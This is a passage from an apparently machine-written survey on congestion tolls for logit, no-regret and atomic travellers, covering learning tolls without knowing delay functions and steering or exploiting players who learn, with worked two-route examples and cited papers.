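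To limit A to a quarter of the traffic, the planner must make travellers three times as likely to choose B as A. With λ = 4, A's delay plus toll must then exceed B's delay by ln(3)/4 = 0.275. At that split, A's delay is 0.25 and B's is 0.5, so the toll has to be 0.5 + 0.275 − 0.25 = 0.525, more than twice the Nash toll. It would be 0.360 for λ = 10 and 1.349 for λ = 1.

### Taste or error

Whether 0.335 or 0.525 is the right toll depends on what the random terms represent. Consider a traveller who is indifferent between the routes under the responsive toll. Route A has a delay of 0.335 and a toll of 0.335, while B has a delay of 0.5, so the traveller must see an advantage in A worth 0.171. Moving them to B would lengthen their trip by 0.165 and save the travellers on A 0.335 in total, so total delay would fall by 0.171.

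If the advantage is real, perhaps because A passes their child's school, they would lose exactly as much by moving as the move saves, and the toll is right. It charges them for the delay they cause, which is the same whatever their reason for choosing A. If the advantage is imaginary, the move would save 0.171 and they would lose nothing. The planner should then charge more, because the toll has to correct the mistake as well as the congestion.

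Transport researchers have studied both objectives. In *Stochastic social optimum traffic assignment*, Maher, Stewart and Rosa (2005) prove that marginal-cost tolls produce the flow that minimises total perceived cost for a general class of random-choice models, including logit and probit (which has normally distributed errors). The result requires that traffic affect only the average route costs, not the spread of the random terms.

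Their numerical example has 1,000 drivers, λ = 0.1, and two paths with delays of 10 + 0.02h₁ and 15 + 0.005h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the numbers of drivers on each path.

| Flow | Drivers on path 1 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, no tolls | 400 | 18.00 |
| Logit, no tolls | 462 | 18.41 |
| Lowest perceived cost | 390 | 17.95 |
| Lowest delay | 300 | 17.75 |

The planner has to charge about 4.7 more on path 1 than on path 2 to minimize perceived cost, and about 11 more to minimize delay. For Nash drivers, a difference of 2.5 would be enough.

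Sometimes no toll achieves the lowest delay. If B's delay in the two-route example is 2, the optimum puts everyone on A, but logit travellers leave a few people on B at any finite toll. Yang (1999), in *System Optimum, Stochastic User Equilibrium, and Optimal Link Tolls*, notes that earlier research had found this kind of problem, and defends marginal-cost tolls by arguing that they maximise economic benefit. That defence works if travellers know what they want, but it does not show that marginal-cost tolls are right for people who misjudge the delays.

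If the deviations are errors, the marginal-cost toll can be too high or too low. Errors pull traffic towards an even split. In the main example this puts too many people on A, so the toll is too low. If B's delay is 1, the best split is even, so a toll of 0.5 is right for any λ. If B's delay is 1.2, the best share on A is 60%. Errors then put too few people on A, so travellers with λ = 4 need a toll of only 0.499, below the marginal cost of 0.6.

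In practice the random terms probably mix tastes and errors. If each term is half taste and half error, the best toll in the main example is about 0.41. A planner who suspects mistakes can also give travellers better information, which does not penalise anyone who has a good reason to use A. With the original toll of 1/4, information that raised λ from 4 to 10 would reduce the average delay from 0.453 to 0.443.

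### Updating tolls slowly

The planner can find the marginal-cost toll for logit travellers without knowing λ. In the model of Maheshwari and colleagues, logit travellers enter and leave a set of parallel roads at random, and on average a fraction μ of the traffic leaves in each period. The planner then updates the toll on every road:

new toll = (1 − a) × old toll + a × y·c′(y),

where y is the current load. To apply this rule, the planner needs only the load on each road and the slope of its delay function. The updating rate a must be much smaller than μ, so that travellers can treat tolls as nearly constant.

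The process has a single resting point, where the loads are a stochastic user equilibrium given the tolls and each toll equals the marginal cost at those loads. Because tolls change much more slowly than loads, the proof can treat the tolls as nearly fixed while loads approach the stochastic user equilibrium for those tolls. Raising a road's toll lowers its equilibrium load. Together with convex delays, this rules out a second resting point and makes the tolls converge.

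For the two-route example with λ = 4, the resting point is a toll of 0.335 and a share of 0.335. Maheshwari and colleagues use μ = 0.05 and a = 0.0015 in their simulations. With these values, a small gap between the load and its resting value halves in about 7 periods if the toll stays fixed. A small gap between the toll and its resting value takes about 310 periods to halve, which is most of a year if a period is a day.

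Randomness keeps traffic from settling exactly. In the long run, the expected squared distance of loads and tolls from the resting point is at most of order

μ + a/μ.

The term a/μ reflects tolls that change too fast for traffic to adjust, and the planner can shrink it by lowering a. The term μ comes from random arrivals and departures, and slower tolls do not remove it. If a large part of the traffic turns over each period, loads will keep fluctuating however slowly the tolls change. The result gives only the order of the error, without a constant, so a planner cannot use it to calculate how far off a particular toll will be.

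Maheshwari and colleagues call the resting point socially optimal, but it minimises perceived cost rather than delay. The distinction hardly matters in their simulations, which use six roads and λ = 100. In the two-route example, 25.5% of the traffic would take A at λ = 100, compared with the 25% that minimises delay. At λ = 4, the gap is more than eight percentage points.

Instead of moving the toll on A towards its marginal cost, a planner who regards the deviations as errors could raise it slowly for as long as another traveller adds more to total delay on A than on B, that is, while 2x exceeds 1/2. The planner still does not need to know λ, and the toll stops rising only when a quarter of the traffic is on A. For travellers with λ = 4, it stops at 0.525.

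### Tolls for a few large players

In an atomic game, a player delays only the other players, so if k drivers share a road whose delay rises by s with each driver, the right charge for current congestion is s(k − 1), not sk. In the earlier example with four travellers, a fixed toll of 1/4 allowed equilibria with either nobody or one person on A. This charge leaves only the equilibria with one person on A, which are optimal. That person pays nothing because there is nobody else on A to delay. The others stay away because a second driver on A would face a delay of 1/2 and a toll of 1/4.

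This responsive charge makes total delay the potential of the game, as in the nonatomic case. With finitely many players, though, total delay can have several local minima, and each is an equilibrium. In the earlier example with three drivers and six roads, each driver has a delay of 5 if all take their long routes, compared with 2 at the optimum. Without tolls, any driver could leave this bad equilibrium without increasing their own delay.

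With the responsive charge, a driver on the long route pays 2, for a total cost of 7. A driver who switched alone to the short route would face a delay of 5 and a charge of 3, for a total of 8. The charge therefore gives drivers a reason to stay at the bad equilibrium.

These tolls also change what learners do. Without tolls, drivers who start by taking the long route 90% of the time learn to leave it. With tolls, the long route costs a driver 7 − 8q more than the short one if each of the other two drivers takes their own long route with probability q. At q = 0.9 the long route costs 0.2 less, so drivers who start there and use multiplicative weights with small steps learn to take it every day. A charge based on each driver's exact effect on the others can therefore make learners settle on the outcome it should prevent.

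Random errors help the drivers escape inefficient equilibria. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) studies finitely many players who reconsider one at a time and choose by the logit formula. Under the responsive charge, the long-run probability of any joint choice is proportional to e^(−λC), where C is its total cost without tolls. When λ is large, the players therefore spend nearly all their time at the most efficient outcome, even if the game has other equilibria. In the example with four travellers, exactly one person is on A about 60% of the time for λ = 4, 87% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 20.

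However, the long run can take a very long time to arrive. In the three-driver game with λ = 10, a driver at the bad equilibrium leaves it only about once in every 22,000 times they reconsider, because leaving costs 1 more. Without tolls, they would leave half of the time. If drivers made larger errors, they would leave the bad equilibrium sooner but also stray from the good outcome more often.

*Dynamic system optimal traffic assignment with atomic users* (2021) likewise finds that responsive marginal-cost tolls favour the most efficient state in the long run. Fixed tolls can hold traffic at an inefficient state if the planner mistakenly aims at a local optimum. But a fixed toll can do better than a responsive one when the planner knows the network well. In the three-driver game, each long route uses two of the h roads and each short route uses one. A fixed toll of 1/2 on every h road therefore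 makes the long route at least 1/2 worse than the short one, whatever the other drivers do. A driver whose average regret is 0.01 can take the long route on at most 2% of days.

Planners can carry some guarantees for atomic tolls over from Nash equilibrium to no-regret play in the same way as Roughgarden's smoothness bounds. Let ĉᵢ be player i's cost including tolls, and suppose that for every joint choice z,

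Σᵢ [ĉᵢ(z*ᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − ĉᵢ(z)] ≤ a·C(z*) − (1 − b)·C(z),

where z* is the joint choice with the lowest social cost and b is below 1. By the same steps as before, social cost at a Nash equilibrium is at most a/(1 − b) times the minimum, and learners' average social cost meets the same bound as their regret vanishes. A guarantee whose proof uses other properties of Nash equilibrium, such as that players randomise independently, does not carry over automatically.

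## How can a designer learn the tolls without assuming Nash play?

A marginal-cost toll depends on how steeply each road's delay rises with traffic, which planners rarely know in advance. They can set a toll, watch what traffic does and adjust. Cui and colleagues gave the first algorithm for learning optimal tolls in nonatomic congestion games from such limited observations, but they assume that traffic is at a Nash equilibrium whenever the designer observes it. Only some parts of their method work without that assumption.

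### Learning from equilibria

Their observation model is called equilibrium feedback. In each round, the designer sets each road's toll, which may depend on that road's load, and sees only the resulting equilibrium loads and delays. Total traffic is 1, and delays lie between 0 and 1. Delays and marginal-cost tolls never fall as load rises. The only other thing the designer knows about the delay functions is β, a limit on how fast their slopes can change. (An earlier section used β for the travellers' patience, which is unrelated.) The algorithm also treats β as the highest possible marginal-cost toll. In the two-route example, that toll reaches 1 when everyone is on A, so β must be at least 1.

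The designer gives each road a piecewise-linear toll function, which connects the tolls estimated so far at some points on a fine grid of loads. Before there are any estimates, the function is a straight line from 0 on an empty road to β at full load. As the designer adds estimates, the function moves towards the true marginal-cost toll.

The designer adds to every toll a small charge of ε times the road's load. Without this charge, a tiny change in tolls could shift a lot of traffic. For example, if two roads have constant delays of 1 and 0.99, everyone takes the second, and a toll of 0.02 on it moves everyone to the first. With the charge, each road's delay plus toll rises with its load at a rate of at least ε. The potential is then strongly convex, so the equilibrium loads are unique and respond gradually to tolls.

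Estimating the slope of a road's delay takes two observations. Suppose the road has load y and delay c under one toll, and load y′ and delay c′ after a small change in the toll. Then (c − c′)/(y − y′) approximates the slope near y, and multiplying it by a nearby grid load gives an estimate of the toll at that load. If the estimate would make the toll fall as load rises, the algorithm moves it to the nearest value that avoids this. With grid points ε/(2β) apart, the error is at most ε.

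The designer still has to make the load change. If a road carries some but not all of the travellers between two points, any change in its toll moves traffic, because the routes those travellers use must all cost the same. If everyone between those points uses the road, or nobody does, a small change may have no effect. The algorithm then computes a test toll by raising the toll on a road everyone uses, or lowering it on one nobody uses, until an unused route costs exactly as much as the routes in use at the current load. Traffic has not moved at that point, but any further change in the same direction will move it.

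The algorithm stops when further information could not change anyone's route. A road counts as known if its load lies between neighbouring grid points that both have estimates. For every other road, the designer has a range of possible tolls. The algorithm checks each group of travellers in turn. It assumes the highest possible toll on unknown roads that all of them use, and the lowest on unknown roads that none of them use. If no group would switch routes even then, the current equilibrium is close to the optimum.

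Each round adds one grid point on one of the F roads, so the algorithm needs at most about 2Fβ/ε rounds, with up to two tolls in each. It brings social cost to within 6Fε of its minimum. To reduce that gap to ε, the designer sets the tolerance to ε/(6F), which raises the number of rounds to O(F²β/ε). The bound does not depend on the number of routes, which can be exponential in F. Cui and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can improve on this order.

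In the two-route example, suppose β = 1 and the designer wants total delay within 0.01 of the optimum. The tolerance is then 1/1,200, and each road has about 2,400 grid points. The bound is 4,800 rounds, or 9,600 tolls, which would take about 26 years at one toll a day.

The actual run is much shorter, and the stopping test passes in fewer than a hundred rounds. Ignoring the small extra charge, the first toll on each road equals its load. Delay plus toll is then 2x on A and 1/2 + (1 − x) on B, so half of the traffic is still on A. The designer then finds that B's delay does not rise with traffic and cuts B's toll to zero at a load of 1/2. The share on A falls to 37.5%, then to 32.1% after the second such correction and 29.3% after the third. The loss is already 0.005 at 32.1%, although the designer cannot be sure of this until the stopping test passes.

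Cui and colleagues tested the algorithm on similar networks, with one constant delay and one delay of x^p. Social cost quickly approached its minimum. The learned toll functions were accurate near the equilibrium load but not elsewhere, which does not matter because traffic never reaches those loads.

### Which steps need equilibrium

The slope estimate does not need it. A road's delay at a given load is a physical fact, and two pairs of load and delay reveal the slope between them whatever led travellers to choose that road. Cui and colleagues point this out themselves. They note that the designer can use observations from outside equilibrium, and might find the optimal toll without ever seeing an equilibrium. (Their guarantee covers only designers who can reach one.)

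The test toll is much more demanding. In the worked case, the nudge that moves traffic is εΔ²/8, where Δ is the grid spacing, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If the unit of delay is an hour, this is 65 billionths of a second. No commuter would respond to so small a nudge, and no traffic counter could detect the response. The proof needs it to be this small because a larger one might move the load by more than one grid step. A nudge of 0.001 would be safe in this example, but the designer does not know that beforehand, and travellers with a regret of 0.01 could ignore even that.

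The stopping test can also pass at the wrong time with other kinds of travellers. With logit travellers and λ = 4, the algorithm would settle on a toll of about x on A and no toll on B. The previous section showed that 33.5% of the traffic then takes A, and total delay is 0.007 above its minimum. The test would pass even if the designer had required a loss below 0.001. This toll is roughly right if the random terms are tastes, but not if they are errors.

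Cui and colleagues leave no-regret and quantal response players to future work. As of December 2026, no published paper appears to have extended their guarantee to either.

### Waiting for learners to settle

The obvious way to adapt the algorithm to no-regret travellers is to keep each toll in place until they have learned, then treat their average behaviour as the equilibrium. How long this takes depends on how accurately the designer needs to know the loads.

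Let k(y) be a road's delay plus toll, and ŷ its load at the Nash equilibrium under that toll. Travellers' average regret is at least the average amount they would have saved by repeating the equilibrium flow every day at the costs that actually occurred. At the equilibrium's own costs, no other flow is cheaper. Together, these two facts give

average of Σ (y − ŷ)(k(y) − k(ŷ)) ≤ average regret.

If every k rises at a rate of at least α, the left side is at least α times the average of Σ (y − ŷ)². Therefore, to halve the typical error in the loads, travellers must cut their regret to a quarter of its previous level. The algorithm's extra charge guarantees only α = ε, so on roads with flat delays the required regret can be extremely small.

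In the two-route example, costs under the first toll range up to 2, so multiplicative weights with the best fixed step guarantees a regret of at most 2√(ln 2/(2T)) after T days. This worst-case bound falls to 0.01 after 13,863 days. Running all 9,600 tolls for that long, one after another, would take 133 million days, or about 364,000 years. Even then, the load on A could typically be off by 0.058, far more than the grid spacing of 0.0004.

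This figure multiplies one worst case by another, and actual learners may be much faster. Suppose travellers use multiplicative weights with η = 1. Near the equilibrium under the first toll, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of four every day, so ten days per toll is plenty. A hundred rounds with two tolls each then take five and a half years, but the designer needs only five tolls, or 50 days, to reduce the loss to 0.005.

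Learning is this fast because the trial tolls are steep, but steep tolls can make traffic unstable if travellers react more strongly. In this example, traffic is stable for η below 8 without tolls and for η below 5.3 under the final responsive toll. Under the first trial toll the limit is only 2.7, and it falls below 2 as the algorithm corrects B's toll. With η = 4, traffic would settle without tolls and under the final toll. Under the first trial toll, however, the share on A would alternate between 93% and 7% and never reach equilibrium, however long the designer waited.

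### What swings reveal

Such swings are bad for travellers, but they help the designer learn the delay functions. On A, the delay is 0.93 at a load of 0.93 and 0.07 at a load of 0.07, so the slope is 1. B's delay is 0.5 on both days, so its slope is 0. If the designer knows that delays are linear, two days of observation are enough to determine both functions without a nudge.

If delays are curved, measuring them at two distant loads gives only the average slope between those loads. This average can differ from the slope at a given load in the interval by as much as β/2 times the interval's width. The designer should therefore look for pairs of days with similar but not identical loads.

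The designer should also keep the daily figures instead of averaging them. Suppose a road's delay is y², and its load alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 under one toll but stays at 0.45 under the next. The average loads are 0.5 and 0.45, and the average delays are 0.29 and 0.2025. Dividing the difference in delay by the difference in load gives a slope of 1.75, but the true slope near these loads is about 0.95. The estimate is too high because the swings in load also raise the average delay under the first toll, and dividing the averages treats that rise as an effect of the extra 0.05 of load. The daily figures under the first toll give a slope of (0.49 − 0.09)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 1, which is the true slope at a load of 0.5.

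It may not be necessary to wait for travellers to settle. No-regret rules keep their guarantee for any sequence of costs, including one in which the designer changes the tolls every day. Suppose that y·c(y) is convex on every road and that, on each day, each road's toll is within e of the marginal-cost toll at that day's load. The inequality for responsive tolls in the previous section then gives

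average social cost ≤ C* + average regret + F·e,

because an error in a road's toll matters only in proportion to the difference between its actual and optimal loads, which is at most 1. The tolls have to be accurate only at loads that occur. They can be wrong on days when traffic visits unfamiliar loads, but those days also supply new observations.

A full guarantee still needs a replacement for the test toll. If traffic stays at exactly the same load, the designer gets no second observation from which to estimate the slope. A small change in the toll may not move travellers who tolerate a little regret, and a larger one would move them but give a coarser estimate.

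### One trial toll for logit travellers

Two of the algorithm's difficulties disappear when travellers follow the logit model. Every route has some traffic, so any change in the toll difference between two routes shifts some travellers, and the designer does not have to search for the point at which they start to switch. With λ = 4 and a toll of 1/4 on A, raising the toll by 0.01 lowers the share on A by about 0.0048. The entropy term also makes the equilibrium unique without an extra charge.

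In practice the response to a toll change can be so small that a traffic counter would hardly distinguish it from noise. If a route is slower than the alternative by 1 and λ = 10, only about one traveller in 22,000 takes it. Discounting its toll by 0.1 would raise that to about one in 8,000.

The new difficulty is λ. To minimise delay, the planner has to know how strongly travellers respond to costs, or else approach the right toll by trial and error. In the two-route example, one trial toll is enough to find out. Before the toll, half of the traffic is on A, the delays are equal, and the log odds of taking A are 0. With a toll of 1/4 on A, the share falls to 37.63%. The new figures are

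log odds = ln(0.3763/0.6237) = −0.505,

cost difference = 0.3763 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.126.

The log odds of choosing A fell by 0.505 when the cost of A relative to B rose by 0.126, so λ = 0.505/0.126 ≈ 4. The designer must divide by the change in total cost. Dividing by the toll alone would give about 2, because A became quicker when people left it, which offset about half of the toll.

Using the change in log odds also removes the effect of any constant preference for one route. If people like B for its bakery, that preference adds the same amount to the log odds before and after the toll, so it cancels out.

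The same two observations show that A's delay rises one for one with its load, while B's stays constant. A designer who knows that delays are linear can now compute the toll that puts a quarter of the traffic on A, which is 1/4 + ln(3)/λ = 0.525. The estimate of λ does not have to be very precise. If the counter had recorded 38.6% on A instead of 37.6%, with the delays measured correctly, the estimate would be about 3.7 and the toll 0.55. About 24% of the traffic would then take A, for a loss of only 0.0001.

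A real network needs more trials because overlapping routes share some of their noise and people differ in how they respond. Two observations also can't test the logit formula, because they are just enough to fit its two unknowns, λ and the constant preference.

### Aiming for a known flow

Sometimes the planner already has a target traffic flow in mind, such as one with fewer cars near hospitals and schools. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) shows how to find tolls that produce a given target flow when the planner can observe only equilibrium loads, not delays.

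The method treats the unknown delay parameters and the right tolls as the coordinates of a single point. It starts with an ellipsoid known to contain this point and takes the centre as its guess. The designer first calculates whether the guessed tolls would produce the target flow under the guessed delays. If they would not, some route used in the target flow has a higher delay plus toll than an alternative, which gives an inequality that the true point satisfies but the guess violates. If they would, the designer tries the tolls. If traffic then misses the target, some travellers have taken a route that would be too slow if the guessed delays were right, which gives another such inequality. In either case, the designer uses the inequality to discard half of the ellipsoid, draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest, and repeats.

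The designer can find the right tolls even if the true delays can't be learned. On a network with a single road, for instance, every delay function produces the same traffic. With linear delays, the method finds exact tolls in a polynomial number of trials, and the designer can exempt some roads or limit what any traveller pays. For networks built by joining roads in series and in parallel, a faster version needs a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of roads. Some networks of parallel roads require at least that order of trials.

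For more general polynomial delays, Bhaskar and colleagues allow traffic to be only approximately at equilibrium, as measured by its excess cost. The method can therefore be used with some players who are not at a Nash equilibrium. With affine delays, the average flow of travellers with a regret of ε has an excess cost of at most ε, and logit travellers with a high λ also have a low excess cost. But the excess cost must be very small. For two parallel roads with delay slopes between 1/2 and 2, the theorem guarantees equilibrium loads within 0.2 of the target only if the excess cost is at most 0.0025, which for logit travellers requires a λ of at least about 112.

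A designer who knows the target traffic may also not need to know how travellers trade money for time. Hankins and colleagues simulate a network like Braess's, where half of the travellers take a shortcut at equilibrium and the average cost is 8.5, compared with 8 if nobody took it. They use a dynamic toll strong enough to keep the equilibrium close to the target of an empty shortcut for a wide range of conversion rates between money and time. At their chosen setting, 1% of travellers still take the shortcut, and 2% would if people cared half as much about money. Traffic approached the 1% equilibrium under three learning rules from three starting points. The method works only because the designer already knows which road should be empty.

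### Following a gradient

Another family of methods adjusts tolls in whichever direction reduces social cost. To find that direction, the designer must know how equilibrium traffic would respond to a small change in each toll. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Learning and Intervention in Games*, calculate this response by treating the equilibrium as one layer of a larger differentiable model, as in a neural network. They either differentiate through every step of the procedure that computes the equilibrium or differentiate the conditions that define it. The second method is faster but requires stronger assumptions about the cost functions.

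The model can also learn the costs. The designer chooses a form for them, including a weight on money and hidden costs such as discomfort, and fits the unknown values to observed traffic. The designer then uses the fitted model to help choose the tolls.

A Nash model fitted to travellers who are not at a Nash equilibrium can still give a nearly optimal toll. At the trial toll of 1/4, 37.6% of the logit travellers with λ = 4 take A. A Nash model fits this share if it assumes that travellers count each unit of toll as only 0.495 units of delay. The fitted model then gives an optimal toll of 0.25/0.495 = 0.505. At that toll, 25.8% of the traffic takes A, almost exactly the delay-minimising share. The model is less accurate for tolls further from the trial toll. For a toll of 1, it predicts that 0.5% of the traffic would take A, while the true share would be 8.7%.

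Calculating a new equilibrium after every toll change is slow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, say that replacing the usual procedure with imitative logit dynamics, a learning rule closely related to multiplicative weights, can speed it up. Their own method does not wait for equilibrium. Players and designer each take one step at a time. Players follow mirror descent, a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights, and the designer uses their current choices to estimate how they respond to tolls.

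In the two-route example, using current choices means raising A's toll until only a quarter of the traffic is on A, as in the previous section. If the designer assumes Nash travellers when they are actually logit travellers with λ = 4, the designer overestimates their response by a factor of about two but still changes the toll in the right direction. On larger networks, a wrong estimate of the response could lead the designer to change tolls in the wrong direction.

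Liu and colleagues also found that convergence can fail when players nearly abandon an option early. They address this by changing the players' learning rule to keep choices away from such extremes. A designer can do this with software agents but not with commuters.

A designer who adjusts tolls by following the gradient of total delay can also get stuck at the worst possible outcome. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two roads, each with a delay equal to its load. If one road's toll is higher by more than 1, all Nash travellers take the other road. Total delay is then 1, twice the optimum, but the designer stops adjusting the tolls because a small change moves nobody and the gradient is zero.

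The designer can avoid this by moving each toll slowly towards the marginal cost at the current load, as in the earlier model of logit travellers on parallel roads. The empty road's toll drifts towards 0 and the full road's towards 1, so the gap closes until people start to return. Maheshwari and colleagues extend the approach to general networks and to any learning rule that would reach a Nash equilibrium if tolls stayed fixed, and the designer does not have to know which rule travellers use. The toll steps must shrink faster than the travellers' steps. Convergence is guaranteed only from tolls near the optimum, and only if some equilibrium flow at the optimum uses every cheapest route. The extension does not cover logit travellers with a fixed λ, because they would not reach a Nash equilibrium under fixed tolls, but the earlier model does cover them on parallel roads.

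The methods ask for different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What the designer must know | How travellers behave | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | The limit β on changes in slope | Nash equilibrium after each toll | Within ε of the optimum after O(F²β/ε) rounds |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Target flow, demand and the form of the delays | Nash equilibrium, or very close to it | Target flow, exactly or nearly, after polynomially many trials |
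| Li and colleagues | The form of the cost functions | Nash equilibrium | Correct gradients, but not a global optimum |
| Liu and colleagues | How costs respond to traffic and tolls | One mirror-descent step per toll | Optimal tolls, if the equilibrium is unique and further conditions hold |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Loads and the slopes of the delays | Any rule that reaches Nash under fixed tolls | Optimal tolls from a nearby start, with no rate |

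The last method needs the slopes that Cui and colleagues estimate from pairs of observations, so the two methods could be combined. Maheshwari and colleagues leave learning the necessary quantities from observed behaviour to future work. With a combined method, the designer would not need to wait for an equilibrium or know the learning rule, but nobody has proved how long the method would take.

### Wrong forecasts and misleading data

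A planner may know the roads well but not the demand. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a traffic forecast to design changes to delay functions. A confidence setting determines how far the design relies on the forecast. The paper's upper bounds extend to coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore to players whose regret vanishes.

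For such players, the relevant bound covers every equilibrium, because learners may not reach the best one. With affine delays, many small travellers and the highest confidence setting, a wrong forecast can raise this bound to 4 times the minimum cost, compared with 4/3 if the planner had not intervened. Christodoulou and colleagues also prove that, outside networks with a single origin and destination, any design that is optimal for a correct forecast can lose all its advantage after an arbitrarily small forecast error. A planner can correct such errors by learning tolls from observed traffic instead of fixing the design in advance.

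Observed traffic can mislead the designer if someone benefits from distorting it. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a designer who learns one player's preferences from noisy observations, while that player may act against their short-term interest to influence later incentives. Costs are quadratic, and the game is not a congestion game. If the player responds honestly, the designer can keep the total loss over T rounds, compared with knowing the preferences from the start, to order log T. If the player can manipulate by a fixed amount in every round, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to T, whatever learning policy the designer uses.

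A single commuter cannot shift the traffic count during a trial toll enough to make it worth trying to influence the final toll. A delivery fleet or a navigation company that routes a tenth of the cars might be able to.

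## Can a designer steer or exploit players who learn?

Players at a Nash equilibrium respond only to current incentives, while learners also respond to past ones. Suppose route A is always quicker than route B by 0.3, and after 100 days a planner starts paying 0.5 a day to anyone who takes B. Nash players switch at once. For a learner who compares total costs so far, A has a lead of 30. The payment reduces that lead by only 0.2 a day, so the learner stays on A for another 150 days. The learner still has no regret at that point, because always taking B would have cost the same. A designer can use this memory to move players to a better equilibrium, or to make them pay more than they would at a constant price.

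### Steering two drivers

Suppose two drivers live beside different roads, and the delay on a road is the number of drivers on it. Each can take the road near home or drive to the other one, which adds 0.5. A driver's total delay is then:

| Driver's choice | Other driver takes their own near road | Other driver takes their far road |
|---|---|---|
| Near road | 1 | 2 |
| Far road | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The drivers are in equilibrium when both take the near road, with a delay of 1 each. They are also in equilibrium when both take the far road, with a delay of 1.5 each, because a driver who switched alone would share a road and have a delay of 2. If each driver takes the near road less than a quarter of the time, the far road looks better to both, and learners who take small steps drift to the slower equilibrium.

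*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies a mediator who can pay players but not charge them. The mediator knows the game, the equilibrium to aim for and an upper limit on the players' regret, but not how they learn. Players receive a small bonus α for playing their part of the target equilibrium, plus compensation if others fail to play theirs.

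In the example, a driver on the near road receives α if the other driver is also on their near road, and 0.5 + α if not. These payments make the near road better by at least α whatever the other driver does. A driver whose average regret, payments included, is at most r can therefore take the far road on at most a fraction r/α of days. The average payment to each driver is at most α + 0.5r/α, since the extra 0.5 is due only when the other driver takes the far road. With r = 0.01 and α = 0.1, drivers take the far road on at most 10% of days and receive at most 0.15 a day on average. With r = 0.0001 and α = 0.01, the limits are 1% and 0.015.

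The mediator therefore promises a large payment but rarely has to make it. If regret falls as 1/√T, both the average payment and the distance from the target fall as T^(−1/4).

Total payments still have to grow without limit, because Zhang and colleagues prove that a mediator with any fixed total budget will fail to steer some no-regret players. In the example, the mediator can break the bad equilibrium only by offering one driver more than 0.5 to leave it while the other stays. Suppose one driver accepts each such offer, the other stays put, and both take the far road again when the offers stop. A budget of 100 covers fewer than 200 of these days. After that, the drivers can stay at the bad equilibrium forever, and their average regret still vanishes.

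### When a temporary payment is enough

Those players are a worst case. Suppose instead that both drivers use multiplicative weights on expected delays with η = 0.1, and start by taking the near road 10% of the time. If the planner pays 0.5 for every trip on the near road, that share rises to 29% in 40 days, at a total cost of about 3.3 per driver. The planner can then stop paying, because the near road is now the better choice even without a bonus, and the drivers continue towards the good equilibrium.

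Something similar works for quantal responders. With λ = 10, the game has a logit QRE in which each driver takes the near road only 0.8% of the time, and another in which each driver almost always takes it. A bonus of 0.15 removes the first equilibrium. Drivers who adjust gradually then move to the second and stay there after the bonus ends. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives a numerical example with a flat tax, which has the same effect as lowering λ because it shrinks payoffs. Raising one player's tax rate to 80% and then cutting it back to zero moves that player's probability of choosing an option from 0.05 to 0.997. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes tax changes of this kind that leave both players better off after the old rates return.

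A planner may be able to steer players without paying them. Persuading one driver to take the near road makes it the better choice for the other. Balcan, Blum and Mansour studied such persuasion campaigns in 2009, including in cost-sharing games, a type of congestion game in which sharing a resource lowers each player's cost. According to *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), they proved that if a fraction α of n players follow the advice, expected cost ends up within a factor of order log(n)/α of the optimum. A weakness of this result is that it assumes those players follow the advice even when doing so raises their own costs.

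All these temporary measures work only if the game has more than one equilibrium. In nonatomic routing, equilibrium delays are unique even with logit errors, so delays return to their previous levels once a temporary toll ends and travellers readjust.

### What the mediator has to observe

If each player makes a single choice, such as a route at the start of a trip, the mediator only needs to see what everyone chose. Steering is harder in games with several stages. Zhang and colleagues show that if the mediator sees only the path that play took, no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for every such game. The mediator may have to attach the incentive to a branch that play rarely reaches, so a bonus that must be worth 0.5 a day on average has to be 50 if players reach that branch on one day in a hundred. If the limit can grow as T^(1/8), steering becomes possible, but average payments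 shrink only as T^(−1/8).

Payments alone also cannot always hold players at an equilibrium in which they randomise. For that, the mediator has to recommend actions as well.

A mediator who doesn't know players' preferences can learn them by paying the players. Raising a payment until a player switches doesn't work, because learners may switch 150 days late, as in the opening example. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead have the mediator play against the learner, adjusting payments to keep the learner's total reward as low as possible. Play settles only when the payments cancel the learner's preferences. If a driver values A 0.3 more than B, the average payment on B ends up 0.3 higher than on A, which reveals the preference. The number of rounds needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε².

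*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) combines learning and steering in games with several stages, where the mediator sees only the outcome of each round. The mediator's average payoff approaches the best equilibrium value at a rate of about T^(−1/4). Average payments vanish at about T^(−1/8), so halving the bound on payments takes roughly 256 times as many rounds. Both of these methods send players signals and assume that they have low regret under each signal separately. Software can do this by keeping a separate record for each signal, but commuters seem less likely to learn separately for each message on a road sign.

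### Free today, expensive tomorrow

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can profit from the same reliance on past payoffs. The buyers use mean-based rules such as multiplicative weights, which favour the action with the highest total payoff so far.

Their example translates directly to a toll road without congestion. The time it saves is worth 1/4 a day to half of the drivers, 1/2 to a quarter and 1 to the remaining quarter. A constant toll raises at most 1/4 a day, or 75 over 300 days. Suppose the operator instead makes the road free for 150 days and then charges 1:

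| Value of the time saved | Share of drivers | Lead for the toll road after 150 days | Days they then pay the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 75 | 150 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 150 | 150 |

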